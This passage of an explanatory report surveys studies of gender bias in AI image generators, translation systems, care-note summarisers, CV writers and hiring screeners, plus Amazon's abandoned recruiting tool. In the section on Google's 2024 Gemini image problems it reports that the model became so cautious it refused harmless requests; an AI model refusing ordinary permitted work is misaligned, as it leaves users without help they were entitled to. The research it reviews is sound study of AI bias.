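Contreras wrote that the generators underrepresented men in stereotypically female jobs compared with the workforce figures. But in the table, men make up 22.5% of the pictures and 17.0% of the workers in those jobs, so women were underrepresented in all three job groups. The results for individual generators are rough because each is based on about 25 pictures per group. Contreras's company makes the testing software, and he collected the workforce figures by asking four language models to find them.

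*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) helps reconcile the two audits by comparing generated pictures with US employment figures for 365 occupations. Generators almost always exaggerated the male majority in mostly male jobs. In mostly female jobs, the Flux models more often exaggerated the female majority, while Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it.

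When a prompt doesn't mention a job, different image generators can default to opposite genders. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 1,600 pictures with each of two commercial generators, using four phrases such as "a person". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, while GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. The GPT model's results depended heavily on the wording. It drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone".

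Wording also mattered in Midjourney, another commercial generator. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, prompted it for 67 occupations, once by name and once by description. Midjourney drew men for 82.1% of the names and 65.7% of the descriptions. However, the descriptions may also have changed the meaning of the prompts, since the one for a doctor, "someone who helps people in hospital", fits a nurse equally well.

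OpenAI's own tests showed a modest improvement. In pictures of one person, men's share fell from 86% with DALL-E 3 to 79% with GPT-4o's image generator. For 54% of the prompts, GPT-4o drew a person of the same gender in all 20 attempts. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contain no figures on gender.

### Which doctors should the pictures match?

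As with Wikipedia's biographies, whether an image generator is judged biased can depend entirely on the benchmark. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, asked DALL-E 2 for 1,900 pictures of American doctors, 100 for each of 19 specialties. Four doctors in specialist training judged the gender of the people in the pictures.

Compared with practising doctors in 2019, the generated pictures had significantly too many women in seven specialties and too few in six. Compared with residents in 2022, the same pictures had too few women in 12 specialties, by 10 to 36 percentage points. Compared with an even split, they had too few in 17. The results differ because the comparison groups differ. For example, if women are 40% of the pictures for a specialty, 30% of its practising doctors and 50% of its residents, they are overrepresented compared with practising doctors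 but underrepresented compared with residents.

The count of seven against six also gives every specialty equal weight, even though the six included the three largest, with shortfalls of 18 points in both internal medicine and family medicine and 27 in pediatrics. A picture of today's typical doctor should probably be compared with practising doctors, though residents are a more useful guide for a brochure aimed at medical students.

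The gap is sometimes too large for such choices to matter much. *Seeing Is Believing?* reports that women were 53% of specialty doctors in NHS England's data, but 14% of those in Deep AI's images and 21% of those in Microsoft Designer's. Neither tool generated any female general practitioners.

A single job title can cover occupations with very different shares of women. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a benchmark of 46% women, which combined janitors, who are 29% women, with maids and housekeepers, who are 89%. The cleaners Stable Diffusion generated were 8% to 20% women, below all three figures. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) instead used an even split between women and men as its standard, and found a significant departure in about 110 of 120 combinations of model and profession. By that standard, a generator that matched the real share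 of women among nurses would count as biased.

### Working men and smiling women

An image generator can draw as many women as men and still give women a narrower role. Leppälampi and colleagues generated pictures of Finnish occupations in spring 2024. DALL-E 3 drew 272 men and 39 women, while Ideogram drew 138 men and 153 women. In both sets, women smiled far more often than men. About two-thirds of DALL-E 3's women smiled, compared with 28% of its men, and the men more often looked focused on their work.

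The women and men in those pictures had different jobs, which could explain some of the contrast. *Strike a POSE* (2026) avoids this by comparing women and men in the same occupation. In its examples from four generators, the man works while the woman poses or smiles at the camera, including when both are veterinarians.

### Forcing variety

Developers can make an image generator show a wider range of people by training it further or by adding words to the user's prompt. Adding "female" to half of all prompts about people would balance the number of men and women in images of doctors, but it would also wrongly show women among the American founding fathers.

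Google's attempt to make Gemini show a range of people went wrong in February 2024, three weeks after the app began making pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

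In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a new model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying users in English. According to 9to5Google, Google said it had improved its tests and had people try to provoke failures before the release. Google continued to block photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children.

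OpenAI tested for the same mistake with prompts such as "the founding fathers", where variety would be wrong. The people in DALL-E 3's images matched expectations 92% of the time, and those in GPT-4o's images 97%. In Balestri's audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew almost every "person" as a woman, and a generator could do this and still pass OpenAI's test. The audit doesn't show whether deliberate tuning was the cause.

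Users can also ask for variety in their prompts, but the results depend on the model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that such prompts greatly diversified the pictures from Imagen 4 but had little effect on those from DALL-E 3. Grok-2 often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

### Translating "o bir doktor"

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" means that somebody is a doctor. A translation system has to turn it into English one word at a time:

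1. *O* can mean "he", "she" or "it", and the sentence contains no other clue to gender.
2. An English sentence needs a subject, so the system calculates a probability for each possible pronoun from the translations it has learned.
3. Systems normally choose the likeliest wording, so, as in the earlier engineer example, even a modest lean toward "he" produces "He is a doctor" every time.

Human translators also have to choose a gender when the source text doesn't state one, and their guesses become training examples. One Spanish headline, for instance, turned a 13-year-old of unstated gender into a boy. Leppälampi and colleagues recount that Google Translate once translated a sentence about a doctor of unstated gender only as "he is a doctor" and later began to offer both the masculine and feminine versions. Offering every version works for a single sentence, but a document about ten unrelated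 people of unknown gender would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions.

Translating from English creates a different problem, because "the doctor" has no gender but its Spanish and German equivalents usually do. In Spanish, "The doctor is tired" becomes *El doctor está cansado* for a man and *La doctora está cansada* for a woman. Once the system writes *El*, the noun and adjective must be masculine too. In German, the doctor is either *der Arzt* or *die Ärztin*. Both languages traditionally use the masculine form when gender is unknown, so a masculine translation may follow convention and still lead readers to picture a man.

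The error is easier to see when the English sentence reveals the gender. In "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" refers to the mechanic, so the Spanish should begin with *La mecánica*. In 2019, Gabriel Stanovsky, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer published WinoMT, a test made of sentences like this. They tested four commercial and two research systems, and all six made gender-biased errors in every target language.

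Gender bias persists in translations by language models. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) examined models with the design used in most chatbots, on sentences where a pronoun shows the person's gender. The translations often seemed to follow learned associations instead of the pronoun. Some models use feminine forms only for jobs that people associate with women, for example translating "the housekeeper" into Italian as *la governante*. Others use masculine forms whatever the pronoun, much as the speech translation systems described earlier broadly tend to do.

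WinoMT tests translations from English, so it doesn't cover sentences like the Turkish one. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) introduces tests for Basque, which also lacks grammatical gender.

Accuracy is not a useful measure when a person's gender is unknown, because either form could be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) therefore examines a system's uncertainty. If "she" in the mechanic sentence became "they", a good system should assign substantial probability to both *El mecánico* and *La mecánica*. A system that gave the masculine form a probability of 99% would be overconfident, even if the mechanic turned out to be a man.

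## How a distorted description affects a decision about a person

A distorted description causes allocative harm when it influences a decision, such as who gets a home carer, and that harm may fall entirely on one woman.

A rejected applicant can rarely tell whether gender bias affected the decision, because she sees only her own result and can't find out how the same model would have scored her CV under a man's name. A researcher running a gender-swap test can compare both versions.

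The error also repeats wherever people use the same model. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified woman. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten give her CV to one model with the same instructions and act on its answer, that chance is 20%. Real employers are filling different jobs and write different instructions, so the true chance would usually be between these two figures.

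### How a cutoff magnifies a small gap

Suppose women's and men's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but a distortion lowers every woman's score by 0.1 standard deviation. The gap is hard to see. A randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. If the bar is *z* standard deviations above the men's average, the share of women who clear it is

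1 − Φ(*z* + 0.1),

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. The last column of the table counts the women who would have cleared the bar without the distortion.

| Men who clear the bar | Women who clear it | Women's rate as a share of men's | Women who lose a place, per 10,000 who apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 92% | 398 |
| 20% | 17.3% | 87% | 268 |
| 5% | 4.1% | 81% | 95 |
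| 1% | 0.76% | 76% | 24 |

As the bar rises, a larger share of deserving women miss out, although their number falls because fewer people are selected overall. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. With the same distortion, an employer would meet that standard at the 5% bar but fail it at the 1% bar.

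An employer looking only at results would need records on about 7,500 women and 7,500 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 4.1% with the usual statistical test.

### Softer words for women's care needs

A summary can distort the evidence about a person before anyone makes a decision. Some British and American care services use language models to summarise case notes, which can go back decades. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries depend on the person's gender.

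The notes came from a London local authority, where social workers wrote short descriptions of older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each note with the gender changed. He left out notes that wouldn't make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two were from 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two were from 2019, BART and T5.

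Rickman compared how positive the summaries sounded, how often they used words on themes such as physical health, and how often each individual word appeared. Since both versions of the notes used the theme words equally often, any consistent difference had to come from the summarising. The table gives some of the counts for the two newer models.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
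|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three of Gemma's differences were statistically significant. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, so a model of similar size and age can do the same task without the bias.

Gemma's theme counts for men and women differed by only 5% to 10%, but its choice of words differed more. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Given identical notes apart from gender, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but the woman as independent "despite her limitations" and able to look after herself. In another pair, it listed the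 man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the woman's conditions as "health complications".

Gemma mostly left facts out of the women's summaries rather than inventing them for the men's. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the models had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the notes.

Gemma's summaries were more positive about women on both sentiment measures. Councils allocate care by need, and a cheerful summary can make a woman's need look smaller, so someone who tested only tone might wrongly conclude that the model favoured women. Rickman had to discard a third sentiment tool because it scored the original notes differently depending on the person's gender.

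Rickman did not measure the effect on anyone's care. A social worker who meets the woman may correct the impression the summary gave, though Rickman thought it optimistic to expect this to remove the whole effect. The cutoff arithmetic would apply if readers rated women's needs slightly lower after reading Gemma's summaries, but nobody has measured the difference. The notes were short, at 200 to 500 words, and the Gemma model had only 7 billion parameters. The finding is a reason to test any model a care service plans to use, but it provides little evidence about how newer models would perform.

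### Younger women and older men

The second case comes from *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), the study cited earlier for finding that women look younger than men online. It used nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Some showed celebrities whose true ages were known, so the gap wasn't just due to people misjudging faces. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones in pictures on IMDb, a film and television database, and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. In US census figures, by contrast, women and men in the workforce have similar ages.

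To test whether such pictures affect people's beliefs, the researchers ran an experiment that 459 Americans completed. One group searched Google Images for people in various occupations, uploaded a picture for each, and estimated the average age of people in that job. The other group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making similar estimates. Compared with the second group, people who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age to be 1.75 years lower, and people who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher.

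Part of that difference may have existed before the search, because participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thinks of art teachers as young women may be more likely to pick a photograph of one. Even the group that saw no pictures of workers gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they considered mostly female. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the search's effect.

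The experiment provides weaker evidence about hiring, because participants didn't hire anyone and the result is a correlation between their beliefs about jobs. In the group that hadn't searched for workers, the more people associated a job with men, the older they said the ideal recruit should be.

Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini in June 2024, write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. Most prompts included a woman's or a man's name, and the researchers had matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The CVs for women described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

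ChatGPT then scored each CV from 1 to 100. Older applicants generally scored higher, and each additional year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's. Between the ages of 30 and 60, that adds up to 1.2 points in the man's favour. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* therefore oversimplified the result when it described ChatGPT as giving women's CVs lower scores.

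ChatGPT gave women less experience and then tended to score younger applicants lower, which shows how a description can lower a woman's score without any rule against women. In ordinary recruitment, applicants supply their own work history, so this gap in the descriptions matters mainly when a model writes or fills out the CV. A chatbot asked to turn a woman's few notes into a CV might understate her experience. If the employer required ten years' experience, a missing year could exclude her.

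The CVs differed in more than the name, so the scoring step wasn't a gender-swap test and can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of experience, which other hiring tests can do.

The study found that both online media and ChatGPT present women as younger, but it did not retrain a model on different data to test whether one caused the other. The Science News headline's claim that biased images train AI models to see women as younger is therefore plausible, but the study did not test it. In Reese (2025), *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*, Guilbeault said the pattern's origin was hard to determine, partly because AI companies are secretive about their training methods.

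### When software acts on the likeliest answer

Some recent language models, called "decision models", are built only to make quick choices. Software sends the model a question with fixed options, the model returns a probability for each, and the software acts on the most probable. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six of these models in October 2026. They were Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, and five open models from Perplexity, Cloudflare, IBM, Liquid AI and the developer Jared Palmer. According to TypeSafe's documentation, "the same weights serve every account", so any bias in Jev reaches all its customers. Havinga found no measurements of bias in the makers' documentation he checked.

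In one test, models had to predict who wrote eight phrases a child might have written, none of which gave a clue to the child's gender. Cloudflare's model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but of its top answers that were either "girl" or "boy", 89% were "girl". The difference has the same cause as in the earlier engineer example, though the share stayed below 100% because the probability varied with the phrase and the wording of the question.

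This result comes from one model on eight phrases, which Havinga wrote himself and didn't check with human readers. It also depended on the forced choice, since clef-flash chose "can't tell" for every phrase when he added that option. A developer could avoid much of this kind of amplification just by letting the model decline to guess.

A larger test used 70 yes-or-no questions about whether a person should get something, such as a loan, a visa or a transplant. Each question was repeated with the person's age, race and gender changed. Five of the six models were slightly more likely to answer in a woman's favour than a man's, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. A shift of 0.10 would raise a 50% chance to 52.5%. The sixth showed no significant difference. Changing the person from a man to a woman changed the model's most likely answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 cases, depending on the model, mostly from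 no to yes. People described as non-binary did about as well as women or better.

If a company acted on these answers, it would mostly harm men. A cutoff has the same effect whichever gender is favored, so a slight preference for women would exclude a growing share of deserving men as the cutoff rose. However, all the cases were hypothetical, and Havinga did not test any system that was making real decisions.

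The makers advise acting only on confident answers. Havinga checked this with questions from BBQ, a widely used bias test. The questions he used describe two people and ask which of them did something stereotypical, without giving enough information to answer. IBM's model named one of the two people 347 times, and 76% of those answers fitted the stereotype. After he applied a confidence threshold, 212 answers remained, and 85% fitted the stereotype. The threshold cut stereotyped answers from about 264 to 180, but it removed a larger share of the others, which fell from about 83 to 32.

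IBM's model was one of the five that favoured women in the yes-or-no decisions. A developer who saw only the BBQ result might expect the model to treat women worse in loan decisions.

### Do bias tests predict biased decisions?

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested researchers' long-held assumption that a model with strong stereotyped associations would also treat people unequally in use. They scored word vectors with the association test described earlier, then used the vectors to build two kinds of application, one that worked out whom a pronoun referred to and one that detected hate speech.

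The researchers made the vectors more or less biased, rebuilt the applications and checked whether bias in the vectors correlated with bias in the applications. The correlation was moderately high in a handful of set-ups, but absent or negative in most. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on the association test without benefiting its users.

Later work suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words from the applications' own test data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Vectors with no measured association still produced a gap in accuracy on pronouns.

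Results for language models were similarly uneven. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), Tan and Celis's version of the association test correlated strongly with bias in a system that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, but another popular test correlated less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that one strong correlation disappeared when the researchers measured the model's internal bias on a different set of sentences. A test seems to predict bias best when it closely resembles the task the model is used for.

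*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a developer who picks the model that looks least biased on standard tests also gets the one that is least biased at ordinary writing. The researchers compared seven models from two families. The standard tests used short artificial prompts, such as "accountant is", and measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English. The researchers applied the same three measures of gender bias to both.

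The standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model. In one family, the middle-sized of three models looked least biased on all three standard tests. But it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and measure, when a random choice would be right in about three. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still produce skewed customer profiles. With only seven models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between the standard tests and the realistic tasks. It also compared one kind of description with another and did not test decisions.

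*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models' associations between surnames and social class affect their decisions about people. It used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest a wealthy family. Seven of eight recent models clearly linked those surnames to prestigious schools and universities more often than common surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest gap, at 62 percentage points. But when the models scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname, the surname made almost no difference to most models' scores. Models with stronger associations were not reliably more biased in their decisions.

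The study counted an effect as practically negligible if it was within 0.10 standard deviations. But a gap of 0.10 cuts women's success rate by about a quarter at the 1% bar, so whether it is negligible depends on how selective the decision is. The five models that met this standard had effects of at most about 0.03. At the 5% bar, a gap of 0.03 would reduce the disadvantaged group's success rate only to about 4.7%.

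The applications in that study contained clear evidence on each point that mattered, which leaves little room for a stereotype to influence the score. Gemma's care summaries pose a different danger because they change the evidence itself. Someone with no prejudice could read them and give the woman less help. Testing only the final decision-maker for bias, whether a person or a model, would miss this because the two summaries describe different levels of need.

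### Whether human reviewers catch the error

Many organisations rely on a person to check the AI's recommendation. This can protect women only if reviewers follow fair advice more often than discriminatory advice. In a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

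The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the reviewers' own biases still affected the results, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published an account of the study. Its earlier account (EU Policy Lab, 2024) said that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. Reviewers who ignore most advice will block some discrimination, but they will also lose the benefits of a fair system and rely on their own judgement.

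People in another experiment relied on the AI far more. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs using simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of a particular race. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026), so the AI had introduced the bias. The experiment tested only race, and people might respond differently to a preference based on gender.

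The best evidence in favour of human involvement comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested candidates, and the recruiter could look through the suggestions or go straight to a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified women and men appeared on each list. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the AI's, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

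The recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the suggestions, often based on its industry or how difficult the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. The database also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which gave recruiters less opportunity to act on prejudice. Kaya and Bogers could see whom the recruiters contacted but not who got the job.

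Outside such studies, few reviewers report seeing a problem. The Brussels Times' *Gender bias 'underestimated' in AI-assisted recruitment* covered a survey of more than 400 recruitment professionals in Belgium. Only about 12% to 17% had noticed biased results from AI, and they rarely mentioned gender unprompted. The survey can't establish whether the systems they used were fair, because a recruiter who sees a few hundred applicants has almost no chance of noticing a gap that takes thousands to detect.

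The Danish recruiters could also search the full database for people the AI had missed, which many reviewers cannot do. A care manager who reads only a summary of a woman's notes may find nothing false in it. To find out what it leaves out, the manager would have to read the full notes, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

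## AI in hiring, pay and lending

A hiring tool trained on an employer's old records can learn to score women lower even if it never receives an applicant's gender. The best-known example is one that Amazon built and then abandoned. Most public information about it comes from anonymous sources in Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

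### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's team started work on its hiring tool in 2014. It built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. It learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool wasn't treating women and men equally for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

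Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the models could still have used other signs of gender among the thousands of remaining terms. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team, both because of the bias and because the tool often recommended unqualified people and produced results that were close to random.

It isn't clear whether the tool kept any woman from being hired. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

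Reuters also didn't report what the models learned to predict, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the penalty came from a shortage of women and how much from past hiring decisions. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 past applicants were women, and 100 of their CVs contained "women's". If the company had hired 5% of both women and men, the word wouldn't help predict who got hired, however few women applied. If it had hired 5% of the men but only 3% of the women, the word would predict rejection. The penalty would then reflect past choices, like the biased ratings in Suresh and Guttag's CV example.

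A shortage of women's CVs could produce the penalty even if hiring were fair. If the company hired women and men at the same 5% rate, it would still make three or fewer hires from those 100 CVs about a quarter of the time, by chance alone. Dividing the data among hundreds of models would make such chance shortfalls more likely.

The tool may also have looked for people who resembled those in the old CVs. Amazon wanted it to search the web for candidates, and the word "women's" would be rarer in mostly male CVs than among people in general, so the tool could have treated it as a sign of a poor match. Goodman explains the bias this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing that a tool built to find similar CVs is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

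### Tests of language models as screeners

A language model can judge a CV without an employer's records, using what it learned from general text. Researchers usually test for gender bias in these judgments by varying the names on CVs, and their results conflict.

The main evidence of a preference for men comes from Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They used embedding models, which turn a CV and a job description into vectors, and selected the CVs with the highest cosine similarity to the job description.

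Most tests that ask a model for a judgement have found a preference for women. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models for scores, while *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) made them choose between two candidates. The benchmark *JobFair* (2024) and *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) both used real CVs with the personal details removed, though the latter tested only models from 2024 or earlier. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) includes the most recent models, covering releases from May 2023 to April 2026.

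| Test | Models | CVs | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | 554 | Select the 10% most similar to the job description | Men favoured in 14 of 27 tests, women in 3 |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | About 361,000, artificial | Score from 0 to 100 | Women 0.45 points higher |
| Rozado | 22 | 700, artificial | Choose one of two | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
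| *JobFair* | 10 | Real, anonymised | Score, then rank | Seven models favoured women in at least one industry |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7 | 120, real, anonymised | Hire or not | Women 14.5% more likely to be hired |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 | 48,048 artificial pairs per model | Offer a phone interview or not | Men favoured by 1.92 percentage points in one model, women by 0.18 to 5.80 points in ten, no clear gap in two |

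These figures measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan ran one test for each combination of three models and nine occupations, and the table gives the number of tests that found a statistically significant preference, not the number of places women lost.

The models' preference for men also looks weaker when the names are divided by race. Among white names, women came out ahead in seven tests and men in five. Among Black names, women came out ahead in 18 and men in four. The combined test applies one cutoff to all four groups, so these results don't contradict it, but they make it hard to say that the models simply prefer men.

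Race also affected scores in the test. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. An and colleagues calculated that if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80 (about 35% of applicants), white women's chances of being hired would be 1.4 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all four also scored women higher.

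Gao and colleagues see a trend over time. GPT-3.5, their only model from 2023, favoured men. Most models released since 2024 favoured women, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap. They suggest that early models reproduced the bias in their pretraining text, and that post-training in later models first reversed the bias and then reduced it.

The first step of that trend is based on a single model, the same one that gave women higher scores in the study by An and colleagues. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two earlier audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found none. How researchers ask the question can evidently change the direction of the result.

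### Why the results differ

Ranking by similarity compares a vector of the CV's text with a vector of the job description, without assessing whether the applicant can do the job. The name is part of the CV's text, so it can move the CV closer to the job description or further away. How often a name appears in training text seems to affect the ranking. In the main experiment by Wilson and Caliskan, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in the Dolma corpus as the Black men's names, and white names were favoured in 85.1% of the race tests. When the researchers chose equally common names, Black names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. This comparison was about race, but a woman with a rare name could face the same problem.

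When the researchers cut each CV to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender gap rose from 63% to 85%. The entire increase came from preferences for women.

Post-training is another likely reason. The embedding models all descend from Mistral 7B, and their developers trained them further to match and sort documents, without trying to make them judge people fairly. Gerszberg and colleagues included a Mistral model that answers questions, and nearly all of their hiring results favoured women. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggested in *Hire Me or Not?* (2024) that training models to behave well could add new biases that run against the old stereotypes. That would fit the shift toward female characters in OLMo's stories. But as Gadhia and colleagues point out, studies of occupational bias in current models nearly always test only the finished model, so they can't show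 which stage of training caused a preference.

In Rozado's test, the models favored women in all 70 occupations, though the difference was not statistically significant for carpenters. The preference was generally stronger in jobs that more women hold, with a correlation of 0.48. As in their stories about workers, the models favored women overall but still followed old job stereotypes.

*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) found the opposite in a similar task. It used 332,044 real job adverts from India and asked several mid-sized open models to choose between equally qualified women and men. The models chose women for callbacks less often than men, especially for better-paid jobs. The models were smaller than many of Rozado's and the labour market was different, and it is unclear which difference mattered more.

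Forcing the models to choose revealed a preference that was barely visible otherwise, as in Havinga's test with children's phrases. When Rozado asked them to score each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average was negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant gap.

The order of the candidates can also decide a close choice. Rozado's models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time but chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. If a test always listed the woman first, a preference for the first position could look like a preference for women. Rozado presented each pair of CVs twice with the names swapped. This removes the effect of order from the average, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose CV came second.

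Adding detail to the instructions has no consistent effect. An and colleagues got similar results with a bare job title and a full job advert. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that 11 models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher, even after researchers changed the prompts or left out interview transcripts. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

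*JobFair* interprets such results using an idea from labour economics. An employer might favour women because it guesses they have abilities that the CV doesn't mention. If so, the preference should change as the CV provides more information. If the preference stays the same, it looks more like a simple taste for one group. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), the preference in *JobFair* barely changed when researchers altered the CVs.

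Names are an imperfect way to signal gender. Keita and colleagues note that a name can also suggest someone's education, income or citizenship, so replacing a man's name with a woman's may change the applicant's apparent class too. To address this, Gerszberg and colleagues also used gender-neutral names followed by pronouns, and the hiring results still favored women.

Comparing only women's CVs with men's can hide the effect of including a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested CVs without names. With either a woman's or a man's name on the CV, one Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower than with no name, and a Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant higher. A test that only swapped the gender of the name would have found little difference in either model's ratings.

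### What artificial CVs leave out

A test with identical CVs removes most of the real differences between women's and men's applications. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's CVs more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often used words like "repaired" and "competed". The research linked these differences to who got hired. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites a study in which women who wrote less feminine cover letters were less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields.

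A gender-swap test that changes only the name on a CV can miss bias. Amazon's tool reacted to words and colleges. If names weren't among its 50,000 terms, it would have passed such a test while still penalising CVs that included the phrase "women's chess club captain". A tool that marked down career breaks could also pass, even if most of the applicants with long breaks were women.

The CVs may be unrealistic. Language models wrote all of Rozado's, using similar instructions, so the candidates were unusually well matched. Real applicants vary much more, and a clear difference in experience might outweigh a slight preference for either gender. The artificial CVs in the study by An and colleagues had a standard format and were only for entry-level jobs. Wilson and Caliskan took their CVs from the same public collection as Keita and colleagues, so the two studies are less independent than they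 look. The collection's uploader describes the CVs as examples from a commercial CV-building site.

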